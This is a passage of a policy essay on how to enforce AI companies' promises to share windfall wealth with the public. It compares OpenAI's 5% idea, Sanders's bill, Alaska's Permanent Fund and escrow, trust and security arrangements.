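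The 5% idea has no published terms on dilution or asset transfers, and a 5% owner could rarely block either. If OpenAI's broader fund owned part of every large company, it would lose little when value moved from one to another, unless the value went to a private company in which the fund had no stake.

Breach is less of a danger once the shares have been transferred. Before then, the 5% idea binds nobody, and Anthropic's plan identifies no outsider who could sue if the company changed its mind. Sanders's bill would create a legal duty, but the penalty for failing to hand over the stock is only $1 million on top of the stock itself, which would be worth about $482 billion for a company valued at $965 billion.

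A company that owes the public half its shares would save less by stalling than one that owes cash, because shares handed over five years late would still be worth half of the company's value at that time. The public would miss five years of votes and dividends, though this matters less if the company pays no dividends.

A captured government could sell its shares too cheaply, vote with the managers or never ask for a stake at all. Sanders's bill would ban sales, and the rules on appointing commissioners would help keep the fund independent. But a later Congress could repeal these protections. Presidents can also pressure independent bodies, as Trump did in March 2025 when he dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission.

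A company that defied the courts could ignore its shareholders too, because a share is also a legal right. But it would struggle to cheat only the public fund if the fund held the same shares as pension funds and staff. Refusing to pay one owner would alarm the rest, and the fall in the share price would hurt the managers. Bridge's proposal to give the counterparty a special class of shares would weaken this protection, because the company could mistreat that class without affecting anyone else's shares.

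### When the regulator is also an owner

When a government owns part of a company, strict regulation tends to lower the value of its shares. The government also has a reason to rescue the company in a crisis. Leddy reported that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has warned that the federal government cannot stay neutral towards AI companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. If the public held a $7 trillion fund, a safety rule that cut the value of AI companies by 10% would cost it $700 billion on paper, twice the fund's planned yearly payout.

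The stake in Intel is a small test of this objection. The government paid $8.9 billion for 9.9% of the company. The stake's value reached as much as $61 billion, then fell sharply to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Trump publicly attacked Intel's chief executive before the deal but supported the company afterwards. He may have had other reasons, such as wanting more chips made in America, so this is only weak evidence that ownership changed his mind.

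Supporters of public ownership can reply that an independent fund would keep the shares away from regulators, or that non-voting shares would stop politicians from running the companies. The US government already has no seat on Intel's board and has agreed to vote with the board on most matters. These limits reduce political interference, but the government still has a financial incentive to avoid strict rules. A strict rule lowers the price of non-voting shares as much as voting ones, and lawmakers would still have to explain smaller payments to voters. The states that asked an Illinois judge to reduce Philip Morris's bond in 2003 were worried about their income from the company, even though that income didn't depend on owning shares.

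Sanders's bill would stop the fund from bailing out AI companies, but Congress could still rescue them with other money.

Norway reduces the conflict by investing its oil fund only abroad, across thousands of companies. An American fund that exists to own American AI companies cannot do the same, but other countries can. Now that Anthropic is listed, a foreign public fund can buy its shares without any promise from the company. The fund would pay full price, which poorer countries could not easily afford. The United States could also freeze the shares in a dispute.

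### Alaska's shrinking dividend

The Alaska Permanent Fund, which OpenAI and Sanders both use as a model, shows that a public owner can also fail to pass wealth on. Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, to go into the fund. Politicians cannot spend the principal unless voters agree to change the constitution. The fund now has more than $89 billion invested in shares and other assets.

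Alaska's constitution has protected the Permanent Fund's principal but not the payments to residents. State law set the yearly dividend with a formula based on the fund's recent earnings. After oil revenue collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the 2016 dividend, cutting it from about $2,050 to $1,022 a person. The state's Supreme Court upheld the veto in 2017 because the legislature has to approve the money each year and the governor can reduce it, whatever the formula requires.

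Lawmakers have since used much of the fund's earnings to pay for public services. Residents received $1,000 each in 2025, the same amount as the first dividend in 1982, but the 2025 payment bought less than a third as much. Alaskans still benefited from the services, and many would otherwise have paid more tax. But anyone who had relied on the formula received less than they expected, even though the oil companies had paid what they owed.

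Sanders's fund would have the same weakness, because Congress would have to approve its payouts each year. Alaska's experience is a reason to protect the payments as firmly as the principal, for example through a trust whose terms require the payments.

### Other protections a company could offer now

A company that refuses to give away shares could still back its promise by putting money or other assets in escrow, where an outsider holds them and releases them on agreed conditions. Apple paid its Irish tax bill from an escrow account, so Ireland did not have to chase the money after the final judgment.

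Cash in escrow is expensive for a growing company. In the Windfall Clause's 2060 example, the company owes $488 billion. At even odds of losing in court, it would need to have at least $244 billion at stake before it preferred to pay. Anthropic's entire share sale raised less than half of that. The company could afford a $1 billion deposit, which would cost it $60 million a year if it could earn 10% on the money and the account paid 4%. But losing $1 billion would not deter a company that owed $488 billion.

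The company could instead put new shares of its own in escrow, which the counterparty would receive only if the company defaulted. This would use no cash, and the value of the shares would grow with the company. Existing owners would lose nothing as long as the company paid, so a board that expected to pay might well accept the arrangement.

A trust would cost more but offer stronger protection, because trustees would own the shares from the start and have a legal duty to use them for the beneficiaries. The company could not take the shares back. The trustees would not also be its regulators, but they would need to be independent of the company, unlike most directors of OpenAI's foundation. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could not currently fill this role, because its shares carry no right to money.

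Existing owners would bear the cost of the trust's shares immediately. They could conceivably accept it, since OpenAI has itself suggested giving up 5%. But OpenAI also wanted its competitors to give up the same percentage, and a company might refuse to go first.

Security over assets gives the counterparty a right to take particular property if the company defaults, much as a bank can take a mortgaged house. In American law, the right usually stays with the property if the company sells it without the counterparty's permission. This would help a great deal in Bridge's example, because Company B would receive the AI business with the public's claim still attached, and nobody would have to prove that B had acted in bad faith. But the claim might not cover a better model that B built later.

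A company can pledge assets to the public as security without spending cash, but its lenders want the first claim on the same assets. Anthropic has roughly $900 billion in spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so it will want to keep borrowing cheaply. If it offered the public a claim at all, that claim would probably rank behind its lenders'.

Small payments that begin before any windfall would be the easiest measure to agree on, especially if they were based on revenue, which is harder to dispute than profit. A charge of 0.1% of revenue would have cost Anthropic about $12 million in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue was $11.56 billion. The company could afford this, as it has already committed $200 million to studying AI's economic effects.

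Small early payments would let the recipient hire accountants and lawyers and inspect the company's books for years before a large sum came due. A missed payment would be an early warning, while the company was still weak enough for the recipient to sue. But even twenty years of small payments would give the company no new reason to hand over $488 billion, so the recipient would still want shares in escrow.
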